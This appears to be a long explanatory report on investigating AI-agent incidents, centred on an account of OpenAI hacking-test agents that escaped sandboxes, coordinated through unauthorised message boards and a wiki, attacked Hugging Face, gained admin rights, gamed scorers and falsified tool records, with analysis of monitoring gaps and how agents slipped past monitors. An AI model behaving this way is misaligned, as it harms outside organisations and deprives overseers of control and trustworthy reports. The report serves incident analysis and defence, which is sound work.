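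The CAST analysis helped explain why the checks were so weak. Programme managers believed the data was uniform across the states and didn't know that the standard checks were wrong for this type of data. Repairs also took longer because responsibilities were unclear, and manual corrections conflicted with an automatic rollback. The root-cause analysis had noted the conflict, but only the CAST improvement plan included changes to incident response.

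Barroso concludes that CAST produced much better lessons and recommendations. Like the comparisons in Leveson's book, Barroso's doesn't test whether the additional changes prevented anything. It also describes root-cause analysis as purely technical, which wouldn't be true of a good post-mortem that looked at why people made their decisions.

The results for STPA are easier to count. In Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein, who works on Google Maps, describes trying it on a design for a system that marks closed roads, which colleagues had already approved. The program would compare the latest list of closures with the previous list and add anything new to the map. But if it failed to add a closure, that closure would already be on the previous list at the next comparison, so the program would never try again. Five engineers found this and six other flaws in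 about 27 hours of combined work, which included correcting the design. They had analysed only about a fifth of the control structure. On larger systems, Falzone and Treynor Sloss report finding hundreds of ways that losses could occur, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks.

Google hasn't published figures showing how many outages this work prevented, and some of the flaws might never have caused one. Its engineers have also had trouble spreading the method. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half of those who registered for a three-day workshop came, and most of those who came never tried STPA on their own systems. Beginners needed expert help to draw a useful control structure. But just drawing one often revealed that a program or a person wasn't getting the information needed to make good decisions.

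*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI and notes that it also works on systems already in use. A developer could start with a partial analysis, as Google usually does. For OpenAI's hacking tests, a few engineers could have drawn a diagram of the agents, the package server, the evaluation team and the on-call staff, and asked how the evaluation team would find out if agents in separate runs started communicating.

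## Finding causes in the agent, its tasks and its training

A review of the organisation can explain how OpenAI's agents were able to leave their sandboxes, but not why they tried. To learn why, investigators have to examine the agents' runs, and then the tasks and training behind them. They usually start with a single run and look for the step where it went wrong.

### The decisive step

A failure often becomes visible well after the error that caused it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. At step 12 one agent retrieved a table with the right data. At step 16 another agent misread the table and left out the film *Demon Slayer*. This was the error to fix, but the wrong answer appeared only at step 19, when the team reported five films instead of six.

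Step 16 is the decisive step, which means the first error from which the run does not recover. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, set out a test for finding it. The investigator keeps everything before step t as it was, replaces the action at step t with a correct one, and lets the agents continue from there. If the new run succeeds, the error at step t was decisive. More than one step can pass, because a run can often be rescued at several points, so the investigator takes the earliest:

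t* = min { t : correcting step t turns failure into success }.

In some runs, this test and the definition in words pick out different steps. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a run in which a web-browsing agent failed and the coordinating agent recovered by giving the work to an agent that reads files. The run became unrecoverable only after a later error involving an invented file path. An earlier dataset had marked the browsing failure as decisive, while *AgentRx* marked the invented path. Correcting the browsing failure might also have prevented the later error, so the browsing failure could pass the replay test even though the agents had recovered from it.

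Agents vary from run to run, so a single replay is weak evidence of what caused a failure. Suppose the agent that mistook a live database for a test copy would choose the right database 60% of the time if restarted just before its mistake. An investigator who corrects the mistake and replays the run once may see the records survive, but they would have survived 60% of the time without the correction.

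The investigator therefore needs two sets of replays, one with the correction and one without. If the correction raises the success rate from 60% to 90%, each set needs about 32 replays to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the correction raises the rate only to 70%, each set needs about 356.

Replays also require a saved copy of everything the agent could affect. A developer can restore a test database, but nobody could restore Hugging Face's production systems to their state on the morning of 11 July and rerun the agents. Many tools predict the result of a replay without running it. In Deng and colleagues' system, for example, a language model judges whether a correct action was available and whether it would have made the run succeed.

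### How AgentRx works

AgentRx is Microsoft's tool for finding the decisive step in a run that has already failed. Finding it by hand is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 62.5 hours on 170 failed runs, or about 22 minutes each. The tool works in four stages:

1. It converts the transcript into a standard format, since different agent systems keep different kinds of logs.
2. It writes constraints, which are rules the run should obey. Some come from the tools' specifications and the company's policies, such as a rule against deleting data without the user's confirmation. Others come from the task and from what has happened so far. In one run, an agent looked up a product and told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, so AgentRx wrote a rule that this number had to match the shop's data.
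3. It goes through the run and checks each step against the constraints that apply to it. Ordinary code can check a count, while a language model checks rules that need judgement. AgentRx logs every violation with the evidence for it.
4. A language model reads the transcript, the log and a checklist of questions. It chooses the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure and assigns the failure to one of nine categories, such as misreading a tool's output or inventing information. It can disregard a violation that turns out to be harmless in context.

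The log is useful even when the final judgement is wrong, because an engineer can check each violation against the transcript.

Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* announced AgentRx along with 115 hand-annotated failed runs. The runs came from retail customer service, cloud service incidents, and open-ended web and file tasks. Microsoft reported that AgentRx was 23.6 percentage points better than simpler prompting at finding the decisive step and 22.9 points better at identifying the type of cause.

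The current version of the paper covers 170 runs, including a mixed group from earlier datasets, and the gains are smaller. The table compares a language model using AgentRx with the same model given only the transcript and the list of categories.

| Type of task | Failed runs | Right step, model alone | Right step, with AgentRx | Right category, model alone | Right category, with AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
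| Shop customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Cloud incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| Mixed, from earlier datasets | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

Overall, AgentRx finds the right step in about 12 more runs out of 170. This slightly overstates the gain, because each AgentRx figure is the best of several configurations. The high scores on cloud incidents mostly reflect short runs, with a median of three steps. On the web and file tasks, where the median is 33 steps and help would be most valuable, the tool misses the decisive step in nearly two-thirds of runs.

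Some of AgentRx's mistakes come from its constraints. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and based the rest of its plan on that. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the run at step 51, but that block was a consequence of the earlier error. An investigator who relied on the tool might have loosened a filter that had not caused the failure.

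The categories also include failures that the agent didn't cause. In a third of the customer service failures, the agent lacked the information it needed to complete the task, so retraining it would be a poor fix.

### How accurate these methods are

Two datasets from 2025 gave researchers a starting point. MAST sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into problems of design, coordination and verification. This helps developers see what a system tends to get wrong over many runs, but it doesn't identify the decisive step in each run. Who&When labels the decisive step and the agent responsible in each of 184 failed runs.

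Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, appears to have the best 2026 result on Who&When, identifying the exact step responsible for a failure 52.7% of the time. It maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious events back to their sources and forward to their effects. On the same runs, AgentRx identified the step 36% to 40% of the time, depending on the language model it used. DeFA identified the responsible agent more often than the step, 72.3% of the time. The agent is easier to identify because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

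Deng and colleagues found that a language model given the whole transcript and asked for the decisive step picks the exact step only 15–18% of the time. Random guessing does almost as well. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it was right in about 16% of the runs by automatically assembled teams and 6% of those by hand-built teams, or roughly 13% overall.

But the simple approach came within three steps of the right step in 61–73% of runs, compared with 69–72% for DeFA. DeFA may therefore add little for an investigator who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway, though it would help an automatic repair system that acts on the exact step much more.

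Scores are far higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where researchers plant a known error in each run. DeFA finds the exact step in 80.3% of these runs, and Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast, does so in 91.4%. ReCast trains a small program to recognise the decisive step from the numbers inside a language model as it reads the transcript. On the original Who&When, ReCast finds the step in only 45.4% of runs for the automatically assembled teams and 33.3% for the hand-built ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Training may also explain some of the gap, because ReCast trained on other runs from Who&When Pro but used a separate dataset for the original benchmark. A company investigating a real incident should expect accuracy closer to the lower figures.

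The task is difficult partly because people can reasonably disagree about the right answer, as they did over the browsing failure and the invented file path. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with this by also grading the reasons a model gives and the action it recommends instead. This is closer to what a post-mortem needs, since a step number alone isn't enough to work out what to change.

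An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's findings to a system that writes lessons for agents from their past runs. On later tasks, agents with these lessons scored 6–15 percentage points higher than agents with lessons the system wrote without DeFA's findings.

### Runs that nobody could have rescued

The replay test assumes that some correct action would have led to success. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that were probably impossible to complete as instructed, so correcting a step would not have produced a legitimate pass. Such a run has no decisive step under the formula above. To apply the test to a safety incident, investigators need to count a run as successful if the agent stays within its limits, even if it submits nothing.

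On that definition, the decisive step in many of the Hugging Face runs was probably the agent's choice to continue after recognising a problem. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that noted attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent identified the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, which shows that a better choice was available.

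Correcting one run would not have prevented the attack. The agent that started the main message board posted its first message at about 23:00 on 8 July, but other agents had already been exchanging messages elsewhere on the package server for several hours. If that agent had never posted, the others would probably still have found a way to cooperate. When hundreds of runs go wrong in the same way, the useful explanation is whatever they have in common.

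### What OpenAI found in training

After the incident, OpenAI examined the models' chains of thought, actions and final answers in millions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives a high score to a cheat, training makes that cheat more likely too.

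OpenAI found cases where this had happened. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, submitted the original code as its own work, and received a positive reward.

In another case, the task itself was faulty. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had full administrative rights, and used them to change the time. It was rewarded for this as well. The reward could have taught the model to take over a machine when its tools don't work, which nobody intended.

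Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, although most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Out-of-bounds probing of the computing environment also increased during at least one of the training runs behind the main model, and was particularly common when tools or internet access did not work as expected.

In the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data with agents that should not have it, rose sharply. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes they generalised from this and improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off.

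OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has observed, but some can still slip through, especially as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable. It also says that a clever shortcut is sometimes what it wants from a model, which makes it hard to separate cheats from useful shortcuts. That may be true when an agent finds a faster algorithm, but it's a weaker excuse for rewarding an agent that gave itself administrative rights.

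### Impossible tasks and long runs

The tasks in the hacking test also seem to have mattered. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If the figures refer to distinct tasks, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, and some tasks that agents have passed may be impossible to solve legitimately. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible, which would be at least 269 tasks. If they are right, OpenAI's models have produced correct answers for 70 or more of those tasks. The estimate may be too high, but some of the passes may also be undetected cheating, because OpenAI's version of the test apparently never checked how an agent had obtained its answer.

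OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it allowed them to reason for longer.

### Why these findings do not establish the cause

These patterns fit the idea that training and impossible tasks led to the attack, but each has other possible explanations. Cheating may have increased during training because training rewarded it. But the model was also becoming more capable, which can help it find more loopholes, and the mix of tasks could have changed. OpenAI improved its search methods after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The improved methods help it find more cases but don't show what caused them.

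The 93% figure partly reflects which agents need help. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, so it has little reason to discuss the task with others. An agent that hasn't solved its task keeps working, so it has a reason to look for help and more time to find the board.

The result for reasoning effort is closer to an experiment, because OpenAI set the agents' budgets. But it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes an agent more willing to cheat, because an agent that works longer also has more time to find the message board. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour of work, it has a 9.6% chance over ten hours, even if its willingness to cheat stays the same. To distinguish the two explanations, OpenAI would have to compare how often agents joined per hour or per step.

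The two models are also hard to compare. The search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how likely agents on each model were to join without knowing how many the company launched on each.

OpenAI ran one experiment. It built a new test that measures how often a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task, then replaced the model's standing instructions and the software around it with those used in its coding product, Codex. In preliminary results, break-ins could fall to less than 1% of their previous rate. This is good evidence that the agents' instructions and setup mattered. It is much weaker evidence about training, since instructions can suppress a tendency that may return when someone runs the model without them.

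### Tests that could separate the causes

In July 2026 METR, the organisation two of the outside investigators came from, published a list of questions for investigating agents' misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned corrections would reliably address its causes. METR also proposes several tests that provide different kinds of evidence.

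One way to find causes is to run the same model again in similar situations. In a sealed copy of the environment, investigators could give some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, and let half of each group find a message board. Suppose 10% of agents attacked an outside system when they had both an impossible task and a board, but only 1% did so with just one of the two. That would show that removing either one would prevent most attacks. If instead 10% attacked whenever the task was impossible, with or without a board, blocking communication would achieve little.

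Investigators could also use a language model to search the training data for similar behaviour and count how often it earned a reward. OpenAI's review was a search of this kind. Such a search can show how often the model had the opportunity to learn a behaviour, but not whether the model would have behaved differently without those examples.

Investigators could test that directly with an ablation, which means removing the examples of rewarded cheating and training the model again. If the retrained model broke out of its sandbox much less often, the rewards were probably a cause. If it broke out just as often, investigators would have to look for another cause, perhaps the training for persistence or what the model had learned from the internet beforehand.

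Ablations are expensive for large models. A developer could repeat only the last part of training or use a smaller model, but the results might not apply to the original. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can behave differently. One retrained model would therefore be weak evidence. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, and their agreed scope excluded its training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of this part of the incident.

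### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find solutions, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that they did so mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

To study the agents' motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers. Each agent could have several motives:

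| Motive the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Of the 100 agents, 97 expressed one of the top two motives and 89 expressed the other, so at least 86 expressed both. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which motive mattered more. When the AI analysts had to pick a primary motive for each agent, they picked understanding the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%.

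Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution, but it might also reveal how the scorer had treated that attempt. Some agents had no clear plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain something new.

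Good evidence favours Wijk and colleagues' interpretation. Many of the agents were confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal, and they already knew how to produce the flags. However, the search for Hugging Face credentials fits either account, because it began after an agent noticed a restricted dataset there with records of attempts at a similar test.

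Rerunning the model would settle the question better than reading more transcripts. Investigators could tell some agents exactly how scoring works and tell others that no solutions exist online. If only the first group stopped pursuing outside systems, the scorer was probably the main reason agents pursued them.

### An outlier or part of a pattern

OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that led other models away from their goals. Some evidence supports this description. Most agents never joined the message board, the attack is the most severe case OpenAI has found, and its preliminary experiment suggests that the same behaviour would be much rarer under its products' normal instructions.

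But none of the three ingredients was rare at OpenAI. More than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved. The company had deliberately trained its research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved generally tended to create unauthorised message boards. The ingredients also reinforced one another, since an impossible task keeps a persistent agent working and gives it a reason to ask for help. Once OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents under these conditions, some cooperation between them was fairly likely.

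Evidence from other companies also suggests a wider pattern. In May 2026, two months before the attack, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts to hide evidence. The report drew on work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic later found that its own agents had broken into real companies during tests. Wijk and colleagues write that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

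The 44 incidents show that such behaviour isn't unique to OpenAI, but they can't show how common it is, because they are only the known cases, with no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), they came from published reports, private disclosures by companies to METR, and cheating in METR's own tests. They also include behaviour much less serious than a multi-day attack on another company.

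Both sides may be right. An attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face does seem to have been unusual, but agents commonly cheat, probe their surroundings and exceed their limits. OpenAI now treats the break-in as one result of this wider problem. The common behaviour matters more for prevention, because a developer can measure it in ordinary runs before the next attack. This requires a rate, such as the number of boundary violations per thousand runs on impossible tasks, measured the same way at several companies. Anthropic's count of six affected runs out of 141,006 is a start, but it comes from a different test with different models, so it can't be compared directly with anything OpenAI has published.

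## How monitoring gaps let repeated exploitation continue

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the shared package server on 26 May. OpenAI recognised 55 days later, on 20 July, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In that time, its staff or security tools noticed something wrong at least four times, yet the agents kept finding ways out. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in an article published the same day it wrote "should have". "Should have" fits the record better, because responders had already found the message board by 27 June.

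A monitoring gap exists when harmful activity produces no signal, or produces one that doesn't lead to an adequate response. The activity may not be monitored at all. A signal may look normal, or several teams may each receive part of the information and never combine it. Someone may also understand the signal but have no authority or duty to stop the system. These failures need different remedies, so investigators should trace what happened to each warning separately.

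| Date (2026) | Warning | Who had it | What followed | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Message board activity and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI describes no response | Not shared, perhaps because nobody had a duty to report it |
| 27 June | Scanning of the research network | On-call responders | They traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test did not have to stop | Looked normal, or no clear authority to stop |
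| 5 July | Unauthorised accounts and code on the package server | Incident responders and their leaders | They had the server rebuilt, and the tests resumed | Earlier findings had not reached the leaders |
| 8–13 July | The agents' written reasoning during the attack | Nobody | The attack continued | Nothing was watching |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an attack by AI agents | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked whether the attack had affected its own data | Not connected with its own tests |
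| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the server | Security responders | They began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Slow to identify and stop the source |

### Places that nobody watched

A developer can have a language model read agents' chains of thought and actions and flag signs of misconduct. Before the incident, OpenAI did this for many of its main training runs and for most coding-agent use by its employees. OpenAI acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the July hacking tests. It left its other safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities, but a monitor that only reads what an agent does would not have lowered the agent's score.

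It is less clear why nobody caught the first message board sooner. That board grew out of training runs in May, and OpenAI has not said whether its monitors covered those runs. If they did, either the monitors missed the agents' notes or staff missed the alerts, and wider coverage alone would not have helped. By 17 June, agents were also exchanging messages on a second package server. OpenAI's list of key events includes no alert between late May and 27 June.

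On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked a connection from an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox. The technical report does not mention whether anyone received an alert. The blocked connection was a warning worth investigating, because the agent had already broken through one layer of protection.

Agents can also act in places their developer can't monitor directly. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent roughly two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki, to swap advice on cheating. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits, and that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent left a workaround for the others on a backup page.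 The activity later stopped abruptly after visits that the researchers linked to OpenAI, which they took as a sign that employees had found out. OpenAI's first statement did not say when the company had learned of the activity. A developer can still monitor the traffic leaving its own network, where thousands of edits to one obscure wiki ought to stand out.

### Hacking that looked normal

An alert about network scanning is much weaker evidence of a sandbox break-out during a hacking test than during other tasks. Suppose every agent that is breaking out scans the network, but so do one in 1,000 harmless agents during office work and half of harmless agents during a hacking test. Seeing a scan then multiplies the odds of a break-out by 1,000 during office work but only by two during the test.

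The message board was much stronger evidence. OpenAI meant the ExploitGym runs to be separate, so messages between them were suspicious whatever the agents were working on. The staff who responded on 27 June may have assumed that the innocent explanation for the scanning also accounted for everything else they found, although OpenAI has not published their reasoning.

People can also get used to real problems, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and let the shuttle fly again. Each safe return made the next case of damage look more ordinary. In January 1986 a seal failed in cold weather, and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the people involved had largely followed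 NASA's rules, so they had no obvious violation to show them how far their standards had moved.

An investigator would need evidence of a series of decisions, each making the next one easier, to find the same pattern at OpenAI. The public record contains one clear candidate for such a decision, the advice of 27 June, but doesn't show whether the people who gave it knew what another team had seen in May. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found rare cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate. Because OpenAI found these cases after the attack, they aren't evidence that staff had already grown used to such behaviour.

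Alarm fatigue has a different origin. The term is best known from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound so often for harmless reasons that staff respond more slowly or stop responding. If 99 alarms in 100 are false, someone who ignores all of them will be right 99% of the time but miss every emergency. More accurate alarms would help, but they would not have helped NASA, whose engineers already knew about the damaged seals and needed a firm limit on how much damage to accept. The technical report does not give the number of alerts OpenAI's on-call staff handled in June or how many proved harmless, so alarm fatigue is possible there, but there is no direct evidence of it.

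### Warnings that nobody put together

Several weak warnings can add up to a strong one. Suppose agents in separate runs secretly cooperate in 1% of tests, and in one test three teams each notice a different sign that is five times as likely when agents are cooperating as when they are not. Each team alone should put the probability of cooperation at about 5%. Someone who knew about all three signs should put it at about 56%, provided the signs are independent. If the company stops only those tests where cooperation seems more likely than not, it would stop this one only if the teams shared what they noticed.

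OpenAI's task was easier than that, because two groups had seen a message board before the outage. Telling the leaders of the July response about it might have changed what they did.

Singh points out that a reviewer can understand one run thoroughly and still miss how a discovery in it shaped what agents did in another. Hiring more people to read transcripts would therefore not necessarily have helped. Someone has to combine the reviewers' findings and judge the test as a whole.

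When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI had another chance to notice the problem. OpenAI was running a hacking test with AI agents, and 11 days earlier its responders had discovered unauthorised administrator access to the package server those agents used. The connection is much easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI had no evidence at that point that its agents had reached Hugging Face's internal systems. But a routine rule, such as checking the company's own logs whenever someone reports an attack by unidentified agents, could have prompted OpenAI to ask whether its agents were involved.

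### Who had to stop the tests

Noticing a problem does little good if nobody is required to act on it. On 27 June the on-call staff *advised* that the test did not have to stop, which suggests someone else may have been responsible for the decision. OpenAI does not say who was responsible, or whether the team that noticed the message board in May had a duty to report it.

OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs. Under such a rule, the team in May would have had to escalate when it saw agents in separate runs exchanging messages, without first working out what the message board meant.

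Staff also need a quick way to stop the right test, and OpenAI is building a tool to find and halt tests by type, agent or task. The alert of 19 July concerned accounts on the package server, and responders connected it with ExploitGym only later, which probably explains part of the five-and-a-half-hour delay. The delay mattered because the secrets that agents read that day included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but an intruder who can interfere with the sensors can create new monitoring gaps.

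### How repeated attempts add up

Repetition ought to help the defender. If a monitor catches each harmful act independently with probability q, the chance that all of n acts escape is

(1 − q)^n.

A monitor with an independent 5% chance of catching each act will almost certainly catch an agent at least once in 100 acts, because the chance of missing all of them is 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

But the monitor has to be running where the agent is. Suppose only a share c of activity is under watch, and each agent does all its work either inside or outside the watched area. The chance that all n acts escape becomes

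(1 − c) + c(1 − q)^n.

The first term is the chance that the agent is unmonitored, and the second is the chance that it is monitored but the monitor misses every act. With c = 70%, the total is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.006 ≈ 0.304, or about 30%. The total cannot fall below 1 − c, however many times the agent acts. Doubling q to 10% only reduces it from 30.4% to 30.0%, whereas raising c to 90% reduces it to about 10.5%.

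Monitoring gaps do this much damage because they leave some kinds of runs entirely unwatched. If a monitor watched a random 70% of every agent's acts, the chance of missing all 100 would be (1 − 0.70 × 0.05)^100, or about 2.8%. A developer that can't monitor everything should therefore sample every kind of run rather than skip some entirely. Roughly 1,200 agents joined the main message board during the attack. If OpenAI had monitored a random 1% of its ExploitGym runs, the sample would have included about 12 of those agents on average, and the chance of including none would have been 0.99^1200, or about 1 in 170,000.

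These formulas assume that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each act. But a monitor that can't recognise a trick will probably miss it every time, which has the same effect as not watching the place where it is used. After OpenAI rebuilt its server, for instance, the agents stored their messages in a different form, and a search designed for the old board might have missed every one of them.

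An alert must also lead to action. Let s be the probability that staff respond adequately to a certain type of alert, and suppose they treat every alert of that type the same way. The chance that the agents get away with it is then

1 − cs[1 − (1 − q)^n].

With s = 50% and the other figures as before, this comes to about 65%. Monitoring everything would still leave it at about 50%. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring produced a correct alert but the test continued, so a better detector would not have closed that gap.

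### Would the new monitoring have caught the attack?

Since the incident, OpenAI has required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI claims that the system it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The agents first obtained confidential settings from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, though OpenAI does not say how long before. If it came only shortly before then, the agents would already have had internet access for two days and been running commands in the hijacked application on Modal for about 20 hours. A warning then could have protected Hugging Face, but it would have come too late to protect Modal's customer.

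OpenAI based the claim on retrospective tests, in which a developer runs a monitor on old transcripts. Such a test can show that the monitor recognises the behaviour in those transcripts. But OpenAI also used lessons from the incident to make its monitors catch more of this behaviour when it reviewed past runs, and it does not say whether the deployed system includes those improvements. If the deployed system does include them, OpenAI tested it partly on the example it had used to improve it. A fairer test would adjust the monitor using only the events of May and June and then check whether it caught those of July. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, which was outside their agreed scope.

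False alarms matter just as much, since a monitor that flagged every run would have caught the attack immediately. Neither the technical report nor the accompanying article gives the share of harmless runs that the new monitor flags, the number of pages it sends, or the share of those pages that are genuine. Suppose a monitor reads a million runs a week and catches 18 of the 20 that involve a serious breach. If it wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, staff will receive about 1,000 false pages a week, or one every ten minutes, and fewer than 2% of all pages will be genuine. If it wrongly flags only one in 100,000, they will receive about ten false pages a week, and 64% of all pages will be genuine. Both monitors could perform equally well on the July transcripts.

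Hacking tests make false alarms especially likely. OpenAI reports that the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym output as unsafe. But a filter that flags the assigned hacking can't show when an agent has gone beyond its assignment. OpenAI also tried the review system from its coding product, Codex. The system checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Judging its usefulness in a hacking test would also require knowing how many permitted actions it would have flagged.

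OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a more elaborate system with four automated layers: activation probes, which check a model's internal calculations for warning signs; a model that reviews the agent's work; an investigative agent; and an automated investigation. People then respond. If each layer checks only what the previous one flagged, layering can sharply reduce false alarms. When one layer wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs and the next wrongly confirms 1% of those, only one harmless run in 10,000 gets past both. But each layer can also miss real breaches, so if two layers each detect 95% of the breaches that reach them, together they pass on only about 90%.

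OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The audits measure false alarms better than rerunning a known attack does, because most current traffic is presumably harmless.

A monitor that catches misbehaviour in old transcripts may not catch it in new models. The models in the July attack wrote openly in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the scorer. Nolan reports that OpenAI tested a later model, Astra, and found that its chain of thought can reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Developers can make this problem worse by penalising models for what the monitors read.

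False records can also mislead a monitor that relies on recorded actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool records in 7% of transcripts. A monitor reading one of those records would have seen a different command from the one the agent had run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate tool records affected the logs its monitors read, but an intact log can still contain a false report of this kind.

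### The 30-minute targets

OpenAI aims for its system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Together, these targets allow up to an hour between detection and a pause, plus the time the monitor takes to detect the activity.

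Under the second target, staff need a good reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently looked for a reason to stop it. The target's effect depends largely on what staff count as a false positive. The June alert was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, but staff who consider scanning normal in a hacking test could still dismiss such an alert well within half an hour.

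On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03. Under the new rule, staff would have paused the tests by about 12:33 if they could identify the right ones. That is more than two hours before the agents read the 956 stored secrets, at 14:43.

Half an hour is still a long time during an attack. On 11 July, the agents obtained Hugging Face's confidential settings three minutes after uploading the file they used to get them, and 26 minutes later the credentials were on the message board for other agents to use. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if paged staff don't respond quickly, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. Automatic shutdowns would save time, but each false alarm could interrupt legitimate work, and a developer whose tests kept stopping for no reason would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

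## When it is safe to restart or roll back

A restart runs a stopped system again, with or without changes. A rollback returns a system, or part of it, to an earlier saved state. Both are quick, and engineers often try them before they know what went wrong. A restart or rollback works when the fault is in something it discards.

### What a restart cures

Errors can build up in a running program's temporary memory. For example, a program that fails to release memory may slow down over several days and then freeze. Restarting it clears the memory, and it runs well for several more days. The flaw remains, but it causes trouble only after some time or in unusual circumstances. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) cites studies that found such intermittent faults to be a main source of downtime in large systems.

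Candea and Fox proposed building software that is always ready to crash. A crash-only program stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering from a crash. This can save time. In their informal comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and reboot but 48 seconds to come back after a crash. The recovery code also runs at every start, so engineers are less likely to discover during an emergency that it doesn't work.

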